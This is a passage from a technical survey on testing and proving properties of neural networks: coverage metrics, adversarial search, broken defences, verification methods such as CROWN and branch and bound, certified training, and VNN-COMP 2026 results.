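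How the program chose its next image mattered more. TensorFuzz's method kept returning to the same few images, and on average only 7% of the available images led to a failure. DeepHunter's method reached 65%, and simply capping how often the program could use each image reached 78%. All 84 set-ups used a coverage measure, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering by coverage finds more failures than altering images at random.

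### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Early papers reported that tests with high coverage exposed many errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that this was because researchers had produced the tests with methods designed to fool the network, not because the tests had high coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea directly. They took two standard methods of fooling a network and added a term that rewarded the search for activating more neurons. By varying the strength of this reward, they could produce test sets that differed in coverage but came from the same kind of search. They generated 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images in all, for eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. They then asked whether the sets with higher coverage were better, and summarised the answers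 in 64 correlations for each quality:

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link |
|---|---|---|
| Success at making the network fail | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Network's answers spread evenly over the possible answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising coverage harmed a test set more often than it helped. The design may explain part of this, because a search with two goals usually does less well at each than a search with one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target. It is weaker evidence against using coverage to describe a test set collected for other reasons, and Harel-Canada and colleagues did not claim that the measure was useless.

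Later work has mostly agreed with these earlier findings. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison with additional data sets and networks, and again a direct search for errors found more of them than a search guided by coverage. Guo and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies from 2019 to 2025 and found weak links between coverage and a network's robustness or fairness. Surprise coverage did better than neuron coverage in several of the studies. In a 2025 study that used metamorphic tests, some measures correlated with the failure rate, but the correlation varied with the test set size, the type of alteration and the data.

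*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), however, measured coverage only of "critical pathways", the chains of neurons that matter most to the output. In every network examined, tests that covered more of these pathways failed more often. Critical-pathway coverage may be a better measure, but the method identifies neurons whose activity is linked to failed tests, so some correlation is expected.

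Newer measures can also have basic defects. Neural Coverage, one of the most advanced, scores a set of tests by how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a single neuron. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, so extra testing appears to reduce coverage. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of ±5 come first, the final score is 62.5, and if they come last it is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the score varied by up to 10.42%.

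Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers have judged coverage measures. Nearly all the studies count each input that fools the network as a fault found, but developers also care about other faults, such as a mistake in the training code or a badly chosen setting. Kim and colleagues therefore planted 101 such faults in copies of a network. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. Images altered to lie closer to the point where the network would change its answer, but still classified as before, exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result shows that a test can be worth keeping even if the current network passes it. After retraining, such borderline images may be among the first that the network misclassifies.

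Another problem with counting failures is that one fault can produce thousands of them, so a tool that reports a million failures may have found fewer faults than one that reports a thousand. *CAFD* (2026) groups failed inputs that seem to share a cause into clusters, and counts the clusters instead.

### Adversarial testing and the broken defences

A fuzzer alters an image and waits to see what happens. An adversarial search uses the network's own arithmetic to work out which small change will do the most harm. Let *h* be the network, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and *L* the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The tester looks for the change δ that solves

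maximise *L*(*h*(*x* + δ), *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attack adjusts the image to increase the error that the network was trained to reduce. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, first calculates the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the error. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error, trims any change that exceeds the limit ε, and repeats the process. People often cannot distinguish the result from the original image.

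If the search succeeds, it has found a counterexample, which proves that the network is not locally robust at that image. If it fails, there may be no counterexample, or the search may have missed one. Researchers who invented defences against these attacks repeatedly concluded that there was no counterexample when the search had missed one.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked by making the gradient unreliable. Some passed the image through a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding, and others added randomness, so that the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. Standard attacks therefore missed harmful changes that did exist. Athalye and his co-authors replaced steps such as rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient,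 and averaged over the randomness. The modified attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

After that, inventors of defences were expected to test them with attacks adapted to their own method, and many did. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues still broke 13 more published defences, most of which their inventors had tried to test this way. No single technique worked on all 13, so the team had to study each defence and design an attack for it. This suggests that the inventors had stopped searching too early. The problem extends beyond image classifiers. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported breaking 12 language-model defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect in their inventors' tests.

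How reassuring a clean result is therefore depends on the search behind it. A useful report states which attacks were used, how many steps and restarts they ran, and whether the attackers knew how the defence worked. It should also show that the attack succeeds when ε is very large, since an attack that cannot fool a network even with unlimited changes to the image is faulty. These details do not provide a numerical bound like the 3/*n* bound for random tests, because nobody knows what share of possible attacks the testers have tried. Certified defences such as randomised smoothing avoid this problem because their guarantee does not depend on a search.

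Retraining a network on the failures that testers have found may repair the underlying fault or only fix those examples. According to Guo and colleagues, the 2022 replication found that retraining on images from a gradient-based attack did not remove the errors found by a coverage-guided tool, and retraining on the tool's images did not remove the errors found by the attack. Another study they describe, from 2024, found that retraining on such images could make a network more fragile, because different alterations had conflicting effects on it. Robustness to small worst-case changes also did not carry over to ordinary new pictures in Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 retest, where a network trained to resist attacks lost about as much accuracy as other networks with the same original score.

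Vekariya and colleagues report much better results. After retraining, their networks correctly classified 80% of a fresh set of altered images, up from 3%, and lost almost no accuracy on the ordinary test images. The 3% means little because the images were chosen for having fooled the network. The other figures also need caution because the fuzzer made all its altered images from the ordinary test set, so the networks had learned from foggy and blurred copies of the pictures they were then scored on. This new form of test-set reuse could explain why accuracy on one of the ordinary test sets rose by more than three points. A fair test would use photographs that played no part in the fuzzing.

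### Coverage and synthetic tests since the 2019 survey

Two of the verification problems listed in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* concern these methods and remain unsolved. One, MV02, is the need for coverage measures with a demonstrated benefit. There are many more measures now than in 2019, and some require far less computation, but Guo and colleagues still list the weak link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. Kim and colleagues add that the field lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults on which to compare the measures. Without one, a developer can use coverage to find neglected kinds of input but has no established level of coverage to aim for.

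MV05, a general framework for generating synthetic tests, has progressed mainly in images, where it was already most advanced. Testers can now add fog, rain, blur and glare to road images in bulk. Guo and colleagues found that most research on coverage-guided testing still concerns images, with much less on speech, text or systems that make a sequence of decisions. Each field needs its own list of changes that don't affect the correct answer, and people who know the field have to write it. For example, replacing one word in a medical note may leave the diagnosis unchanged or reverse it.

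## How a property of a neural network is proved

A test runs a network on one input at a time, whereas a proof tool covers a whole set of inputs at once. The user gives the tool a network and specifies what would count as a counterexample, usually in the VNN-LIB file format. To prove that an output *y* never exceeds 1.5, the user asks for an allowed input that makes *y* greater than 1.5, and the tool has to show that no such input exists.

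A very small network is enough to show how the main methods work. It takes one number *x* between −1 and 1 and computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The property to prove is *y* ≤ 1.5. One of *h*₁ and *h*₂ is always zero and the other equals |*x*|, so *y* equals |*x*| and never exceeds 1. A person can see this at a glance, but a tool needs a procedure that also works for thousands of ReLUs.

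### Why ReLUs create cases

Without ReLUs, a network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each output is a linear function of the inputs. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the usual verification questions about such a network are linear programs, in which a solver maximises a linear expression within linear limits. Computers can solve very large linear programs quickly.

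A ReLU is either active, when it passes its input on, or inactive, when it returns zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear. The two ReLUs in the example have four combinations of states. Two can occur only at *x* = 0, which leaves one case where *y* = *x* and another where *y* = −*x*. A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 ReLUs, which is few by modern standards, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

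In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, here by running the network on the proposed counterexample. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known method solves every instance of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

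Their proof rewrites a known hard problem, 3-SAT, as a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Katz and colleagues write true as 1, false as 0 and "not *c*" as 1 − *c*. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are the three parts of a clause, then

1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values, so a list of *m* clauses can be satisfied exactly when some input produces a total of *m*. A tool that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

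The published proof had two gaps. Each network input was meant to represent true or false, so Katz and colleagues added two ReLUs per input to exclude values far from 0 and 1. But at 0.5 both ReLUs return zero, which their condition allows, so 0.5 is not excluded. They also assumed without proof that if a counterexample exists, one can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, fixed both gaps, so the result still holds.

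The problem mostly remains hard for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange showed that it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete even for networks with a single input and four neurons per layer, if the number of layers is unlimited. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer. Having few inputs does not help in general either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that, under a standard assumption, no method can do much better in the worst case than listing every region in which the network is linear.

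Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, considered whether the hard cases depend on perfectly tuned weights. They do not, because the problem stays hard when small random noise changes every weight. He also mentions a construction that uses the worked example as a building block. Take some points joined by links, give each point a number between 0 and 1, and for each link add

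ReLU(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) + ReLU(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) = |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|.

The largest possible total is the largest number of links that can run between two groups when the points are split into those groups. Finding that number is a hard problem called MAX-CUT. For three points joined in a triangle, the answer is 2, because two of the points must share a group. So a pair of ReLUs that is trivial on its own can become part of a very hard problem when hundreds of pairs share the same inputs.

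All these results concern the worst case. Soltanalian says his theorem does not show that trained networks are usually hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved one property for 42 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, in about 11 minutes per network. They needed 52,080 case splits in total, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ cases possible for a single network. Another property took almost three hours per network on average, and their tool ran out of time on four networks. The difficulty therefore depends on the property as well as the size of the network.

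NP-completeness also doesn't rule out a fast tool that is sound but sometimes answers "unknown".

### Bounds from intervals and other shapes

The method that needs the least computation calculates a range for each number in the network. If *x* is between −1 and 1, then *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each between 0 and 1, and *y* is between 0 and 2. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, the proof fails. The bound *y* ≤ 2 is true but loose because the method does not account for *h*₁ and *h*₂ depending on the same *x*. For *y* to reach 2, *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

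A failed bound does not disprove the property, because the calculated range may include outputs that the network can never produce. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls this a one-sided check. For the same reason, *VeriFlow* (2024) notes that these methods cannot supply a counterexample. But they are very fast. Computing interval bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice, once for the lower ends of the ranges and once for the upper ends.

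Interval bounds are the simplest form of abstract interpretation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) traces abstract interpretation to Cousot and Cousot's 1977 work on ordinary computer programs. The tool replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it, then calculates how each layer changes the shape. If everything in the final shape satisfies the output condition, so does every real output.

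More elaborate shapes can record how values depend on each other. In a zonotope, the tool writes each value as a sum of terms that other values can share. The textbook gives the example of a network that computes −*x* + *x* for *x* between 0 and 1. Intervals give a range from −1 to 1, while a zonotope gives exactly 0. Convex polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces and no dents, can be tighter still. For a ReLU whose input runs from −1 to 1, the interval method encloses the graph in a box of area 2, the usual zonotope encloses it in a parallelogram of area 1, and the best polyhedron is a triangle of area ½. But to find the range of a value within a general polyhedron, the tool has to solve a linear program, which is much slower than adding up the terms of a zonotope.

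*Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) describes a robustness property that a verifier can prove with two zonotopes but not with one, because two together fit the bent set of values more closely.

### Linear bounds: CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input *z* of a ReLU lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

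α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, both ReLUs have *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, which gives

*h*₁ ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (1 − *x*)/2.

Adding these gives *y* ≤ 1, because *x* cancels. This proves the property without any cases, and the bound happens to be exact.

In a larger network, CROWN works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces a ReLU with its upper line if increasing that ReLU's value would raise the output, and with its lower line if increasing it would lower the output. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound is a linear expression in the inputs. A simple formula then gives the largest value of that expression over the allowed inputs. Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one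 processor core, while Reluplex can take several hours on a network of 300. CROWN also works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which some networks use instead of ReLU.

No single choice of the lower slope α is best. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that tighter lines on individual neurons can sometimes loosen the final bound. If the tool looks for the smallest value of *y* in the example, using slope α for *h*₁ and β for *h*₂, it finds *y* ≥ (α − β)*x*. Equal slopes give *y* ≥ 0, which is exact, but slopes of 1 and 0 give only *y* ≥ −1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes automatically to improve the final bound.

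Linear bounds usually work less well than they do in the example. In the triangle, they show that each link contributes at most 1, so the total is at most 3, although the true maximum is 2. Changing the slopes doesn't help, because only the upper lines enter this bound. To prove a limit of 2.5, a tool must consider separate cases.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts with a fast bound and divides the problem only if that bound is too loose. In the example, the interval method fails on the whole range from −1 to 1, so the tool splits the range at *x* = 0. For *x* from 0 to 1, *h*₁ is between 0 and 1, and *h*₂ is 0 because its input is never positive, so *y* ≤ 1. For *x* from −1 to 0, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is between 0 and 1, so again *y* ≤ 1. The two halves cover every allowed input, so the property is proved.

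A tool can split either the range of an input or the state of a ReLU. PyRAT, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on large networks, because an image has too many inputs to split one by one. In the triangle example, both methods produce the same cases, which are the six possible orders of the three numbers. In each order, the total is twice the difference between the largest and the smallest number, which is at most 2.

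The method is complete for ReLU networks because, at worst, the tool fixes the state of every ReLU and solves the linear program that remains in each case. It can usually stop much earlier, because each split narrows the ranges of other neurons and settles some of them. In the example, a single split settled both ReLUs. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

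The order of the splits greatly affects the running time. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes a tool that calculates quick bounds for several possible splits and chooses the most promising. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool in recent competitions, builds the splits into its linear bounds and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. Several tools search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, often with the gradient attacks that testers use, because a counterexample ends the task.

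### Encodings for general solvers

The whole question can also be written as a list of constraints for a general-purpose solver. An SMT solver combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. In the example, it receives −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1, the network's equations and the condition *y* > 1.5. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two statements. For *h*₁, either *x* ≥ 0 and *h*₁ = *x*, or *x* ≤ 0 and *h*₁ = 0. The solver finds a contradiction under every combination of choices, which proves the property.

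Trying every combination of ReLU cases quickly becomes impractical, so Reluplex delays the choices. It temporarily lets a ReLU's output differ from the value its input requires, then adjusts one or the other to repair the mismatch. It considers the ReLU's two cases separately only after it has repaired the same ReLU five times. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers on eight simple tasks, with a four-hour limit per task. Two of the general solvers finished no tasks and the other two finished two each. Reluplex finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

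A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange describe the standard encoding, which for *h*₁ in the example becomes

*x* = *h*₁ − *s*₁, 0 ≤ *h*₁ ≤ 1 − δ₁, 0 ≤ *s*₁ ≤ δ₁, with δ₁ equal to 0 or 1.

If δ₁ is 0, then *s*₁ must be 0 and *h*₁ = *x*, so the ReLU is active. If δ₁ is 1, then *h*₁ = 0 and the ReLU is inactive. In other networks, upper limits on the size of the ReLU's input replace the 1s that bound *h*₁ and *s*₁. The encoding therefore works only if such limits exist, and in general they exist only if the network's inputs are bounded.

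These solvers usually begin by letting δ₁ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The constraints then give *h*₁ ≤ 1 − δ₁ and *h*₁ = *x* + *s*₁ ≤ *x* + δ₁. Adding these and dividing by 2 gives *h*₁ ≤ (*x* + 1)/2, which is CROWN's upper line. If the resulting bound is too loose, the solver splits on δ₁ = 0 and δ₁ = 1, just as branch and bound splits on the state of a ReLU. The methods are similar, and modern tools combine them. For smaller networks, for example, α,β-CROWN computes tight linear bounds, then passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

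| Method | Result on the example | Complete for ReLU networks? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | *y* ≤ 2, no proof | No | About two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | *y* ≤ 1, proved | No | More than intervals, and rising with the number of shared terms |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | *y* ≤ 1, proved | No | About a minute for 10,000 neurons in 2018 |
| Branch and bound | *y* ≤ 1 on each half, proved | Yes | Up to 2ⁿ cases for *n* ReLUs |
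| SMT solver | No counterexample, proved | Yes | Up to 2ⁿ cases; often hours for 300 ReLUs in 2017 |
| Mixed-integer solver | Largest *y* is 1, proved | Yes, if the inputs are bounded | Up to 2ⁿ cases |

Complete tools can still fail to settle a property in practice, but they often fail on different ones. König used five complete CPU-based tools to check 2,500 robustness properties of ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. Of these properties, 1,913 were settled by at least one tool, but only 42 by all five. An engineer who gets no answer from one complete tool therefore has good reason to try another.

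### Training networks that are easier to prove

Developers can also make proofs easier by changing the network. Certified training reduces the error on the training examples, as ordinary training does, but also reduces an upper bound on the error that any small change to an example could cause. The tool has to recalculate this bound throughout training, so it generally uses a method that takes little compute, such as intervals. Over time, the weights shift towards values that make the interval bounds tight.

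The worked example shows why this can reduce accuracy. Suppose |*x*| is the right answer for every input. The interval bound of 2 is above the limit of 1.5, so certified training would treat the network as unsafe even though every output is correct. Training could lower the bound to exactly 1.5 by multiplying the output by 0.75. The proof would then succeed, but the network would give the wrong answer for every input except 0.

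Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, which balances the interval bound against the errors that an actual attack finds, and then checked 60,000 robustness properties of them. Ladner and colleagues give the results for four of these classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Standard accuracy is the score on unaltered test images, and certified accuracy counts only the correct answers for which α,β-CROWN also proved local robustness. With ε = 8/255, each colour value can change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

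| ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images right. At ε = 8/255, the network of normal width misclassifies about 43 in every 100 unaltered images, so the loss of accuracy is large. It classifies about another 20 correctly, but a small change to the image can make it wrong. Better proof tools could add little to its certified accuracy, because only 1.34% of the properties remain undecided.

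At ε = 2/255, the tool has more effect on the results. The wider network has lower certified accuracy, but if every undecided property were true, its score would rise to 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the other network. The wider network may therefore be more robust, and its certified accuracy may be lower only because its properties are harder to prove.

The figures don't show how much of the accuracy was lost to robustness itself and how much to making the robustness provable. Either way, a developer who needs an accurate classifier for ordinary photographs would have trouble justifying the loss at ε = 8/255. Accepting lower accuracy in exchange for a proof may be easier to justify for a network with a few physical inputs, where the safe range of outputs is clear and a wrong output could injure someone.

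### Proofs about a network that controls a machine

A network that steers a vehicle affects its own later inputs, so proving it safe requires calculating which states the whole system can reach, not just checking a single decision. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare four tools for this task in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The tools start with a set of possible initial states and bound the commands the network could give in those states. They then use the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach before the next command. That set becomes the starting set for the next step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

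The main difficulty is that looseness builds up. Let *x* be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and let a controller made from the same two ReLUs choose the correction

*u* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2.

The value of *u* always equals *x*/2, so the new distance, *x* − *u*, is half the old one. The interval method, however, gives only the bounds −0.5 to 0.5 for *u* and −1.5 to 1.5 for *x* − *u*. The range for the distance grows by half at every step. After ten steps it extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true distance is less than 0.001.

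Linear bounds do better because they keep *x* in the formula. With lower slopes of ½, they show that *u* is within ¼ of *x*/2. This means *x* − *u* is also within ¼ of *x*/2, so it lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The range now shrinks at every step, so the tool can prove that the vehicle never gets further than 1 from the centre. CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools, combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, which describe the machine's motion by a polynomial plus a range for the error.

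In one of the competition's tasks, on adaptive cruise control, the car in front suddenly brakes, and the tool must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The safe distance is 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at the current speed, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The network controlling the car behind has five layers of 20 neurons and issues a command every tenth of a second, so the tool has to follow 50 decisions. The initial gap can be anything from 79 to 100 metres, and the proof must cover every value in that range.

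A proof about a model may not hold for the real system if the two differ even slightly. Another of the tools, immrax, supports only controllers that respond continuously, so it analyses the cruise control as if the network issued new commands at every instant. Its proof would apply to a slightly different system from one that waits a tenth of a second between commands.

A proof that covers the next five seconds also doesn't show that the system is safe after that. To cover unlimited time, engineers look for a certificate, a function that shows the system can never leave a safe region. In the lane example, |*x*| works as a certificate because it halves at every step. The tool then needs to check only one step, but from every state in the region. Ladner and colleagues include tasks of this kind for systems with two to six state variables. In a related set of tasks about a small drone, the engineers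 replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second neural network that approximates them. The proof therefore covers the approximation, and someone still has to establish how closely the real drone follows it.

### From the proved property to the requirement

Engineers sometimes choose a property that rules out behaviour that is not a fault. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to one property in 35 networks, but the engineers later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable.

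The set of inputs can also match the requirement poorly. The textbook considers a handwritten 7 with one small white dot added, which changes a few pixels from fully black to fully white. A limit on the largest change to any pixel would have to be 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 to include this image. That limit also allows an entirely black image, which no classifier can be expected to recognise as a 7. A limit on the sum of the squared changes excludes the black image and includes the one with the dot, but intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra can only approximate the resulting round set.

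Some researchers define the inputs by a physical change instead. In one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks, the tool must show that an indoor robot still recognises an object when the robot's camera moves. This is much closer to what an engineer would ask for, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a second network to generate distorted versions of a handwritten digit, and the tool checks the classifier on everything the generator can produce within a given range. How useful the result is depends on whether the generator's distortions resemble those that occur in use.

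The mathematics also differs from the product because most tools reason about exact real numbers, while computers round at each step. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit can become valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network. Some tools account for rounding in their bounds, but not all do yet.

The gap is especially wide for language. One set of tasks in the competition is based on the requirement that a chatbot say it is not human when someone asks. The researchers collected sentences that ask this question, reworded them, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. For each original sentence, they drew the smallest box that contained all its versions. The tool then has to prove that a small network with 128 hidden neurons gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Many points in the box correspond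 to no sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers or the chatbot that has to reply.

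## What proof tools achieve in competition

Researchers who introduce a proof method usually test it on problems they chose themselves. The organisers of the yearly VNN-COMP competition run many tools on the same problems.

### The 2026 competition

The organisers run the tools on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three machine types that cost the same, and ten of the thirteen tools in 2026 used a type with a graphics processor. Networks are supplied in the standard ONNX file format and properties in VNN-LIB. Whoever proposes a set of problems also sets the time limit for each one, and a whole set should normally take no more than six hours. A correct answer scores 10 points, a wrong answer scores −150, and a tool that gives up or runs out of time scores 0. The organisers then rescale the scores on each set so that the best tool gets 100, which means a set of 12 problems counts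 as much as a set of 1,080.

The main track had 24 sets with 3,373 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and PyRAT third with 2,679.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck combines known techniques, such as zonotopes, linear bounds and a mixed-integer solver, with a fast branch-and-bound program that may be new. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck and 58 from nnenum, an older tool that Wehbe and Bak also entered.

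SuperSimple, at the other extreme, is a deliberately basic entry by Konstantin Kaulen. It runs a standard gradient attack, then tries linear bounds once without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Most of the extra work in the leading tools therefore goes into proofs.

### What the tools proved

The table gives the winner's results on seven of the 24 sets.

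| Networks | Parameters in each network | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
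| Object recognition for an indoor robot | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| German road signs | 905,000–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Progress is clearest on the collision-avoidance networks, which come from the system that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. At that time, some properties took days to check, and other checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of about two minutes per property.

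VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and the winning tool proved all 18 of the network's properties. Some properties allow a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. As with any local robustness proof, each proof covers only small changes to one photograph.

The indoor robot's camera shifts by only about 10⁻⁵ metres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees, but the winner found counterexamples to six of the 100 properties. These may not be real camera images, because the properties let each pixel vary independently within its range, including in combinations that no camera position would produce.

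The sentence classifiers have 128 hidden units and take lists of numbers (embeddings) as input instead of text. The winner proved or disproved every property for them, and 61% were false. As with the robot's images, a counterexample may not match any real sentence, so it does not show that a user could trigger the error.

### Are models still too large?

Brundage and colleagues objected in 2020 that most real models were too large for proof tools. The VGG-16 result weakens this objection for image classifiers, but VGG-16 dates from 2014, and the largest language models are thousands of times bigger. Proving properties of language models also raises other difficulties.

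Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but the winner left 77 of their 200 properties undecided. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The proposers had also removed every image that a simple method could settle, so the remaining properties were harder than average. The proposers had cut the transformers to two or three layers, and the resulting models classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so they were not useful products.

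Progress in a single year is modest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools competed on 16 sets in the main track, and that α,β-CROWN won by settling 2,575 properties. The 2026 total is 589 higher, but most of the increase comes from eight sets not in the main track in 2025. On the 16 sets used in both years, the 2026 winner settled 2,615 of 2,709 properties. Some of these sets had changed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the older problems are now too easy to measure much further progress.

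The newer sets are harder. One has 60 of Kaulen's 60,000 robustness properties, including some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. The winner settled 38 of the 60.

### What the scores leave out

The success rate depends on choices the competitors made, so a score of 94% does not mean that an engineer has a 94% chance of settling a property of their own network. A set of problems enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and they have little reason to vote for problems their tools can't read. The winning team also proposed seven of the 24 sets, one of them with outside researchers, and Bak proposed or co-proposed three. These proposals did not necessarily favour their own tools, because the winning team removed images that plain CROWN could already handle from several of the sets.

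Developers can also adapt their tools to the problems, most of which they have seen before. König instead ran three tools that use graphics processors with their default settings, as an ordinary user might. He tested each on 2,500 robustness properties of ReLU networks for handwritten digits and another 2,500 for small photographs. α,β-CROWN settled the most properties on the digits, with 2,247, but on the photographs it settled 1,828 while BaDNB settled 2,332. The tools were versions from around 2022, so these counts are out of date, but choosing a tool by its overall rank is still risky because the best tool can differ from one set of problems to another.

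VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the file format that the competition adopted in 2026, may lead to more useful problems because it can express properties that involve several networks at once. In ongoing validation, an engineer could use it to ask whether a retrained network always gives an answer close to that of the version it replaces.

### Wrong answers

Proof tools must make no mistakes for their results to be "irrefutable evidence", as Ashmore and colleagues call them. In the 2026 competition, the organisers marked 1,135 answers from eight of the thirteen tools as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample.

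| Tool | Wrong answers | Where they occurred | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 sets, including 661 on the sentence classifiers | Bug in the code that processes counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the sentence classifiers, 8 on networks with planted counterexamples | None |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on the sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere | None |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic problems with known answers | None |
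| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on collision avoidance | None |
| SobolBox | 2 | Networks that generate images | None |
| CORA | 1 | Logic problems with known answers | None |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Networks with planted counterexamples | None |

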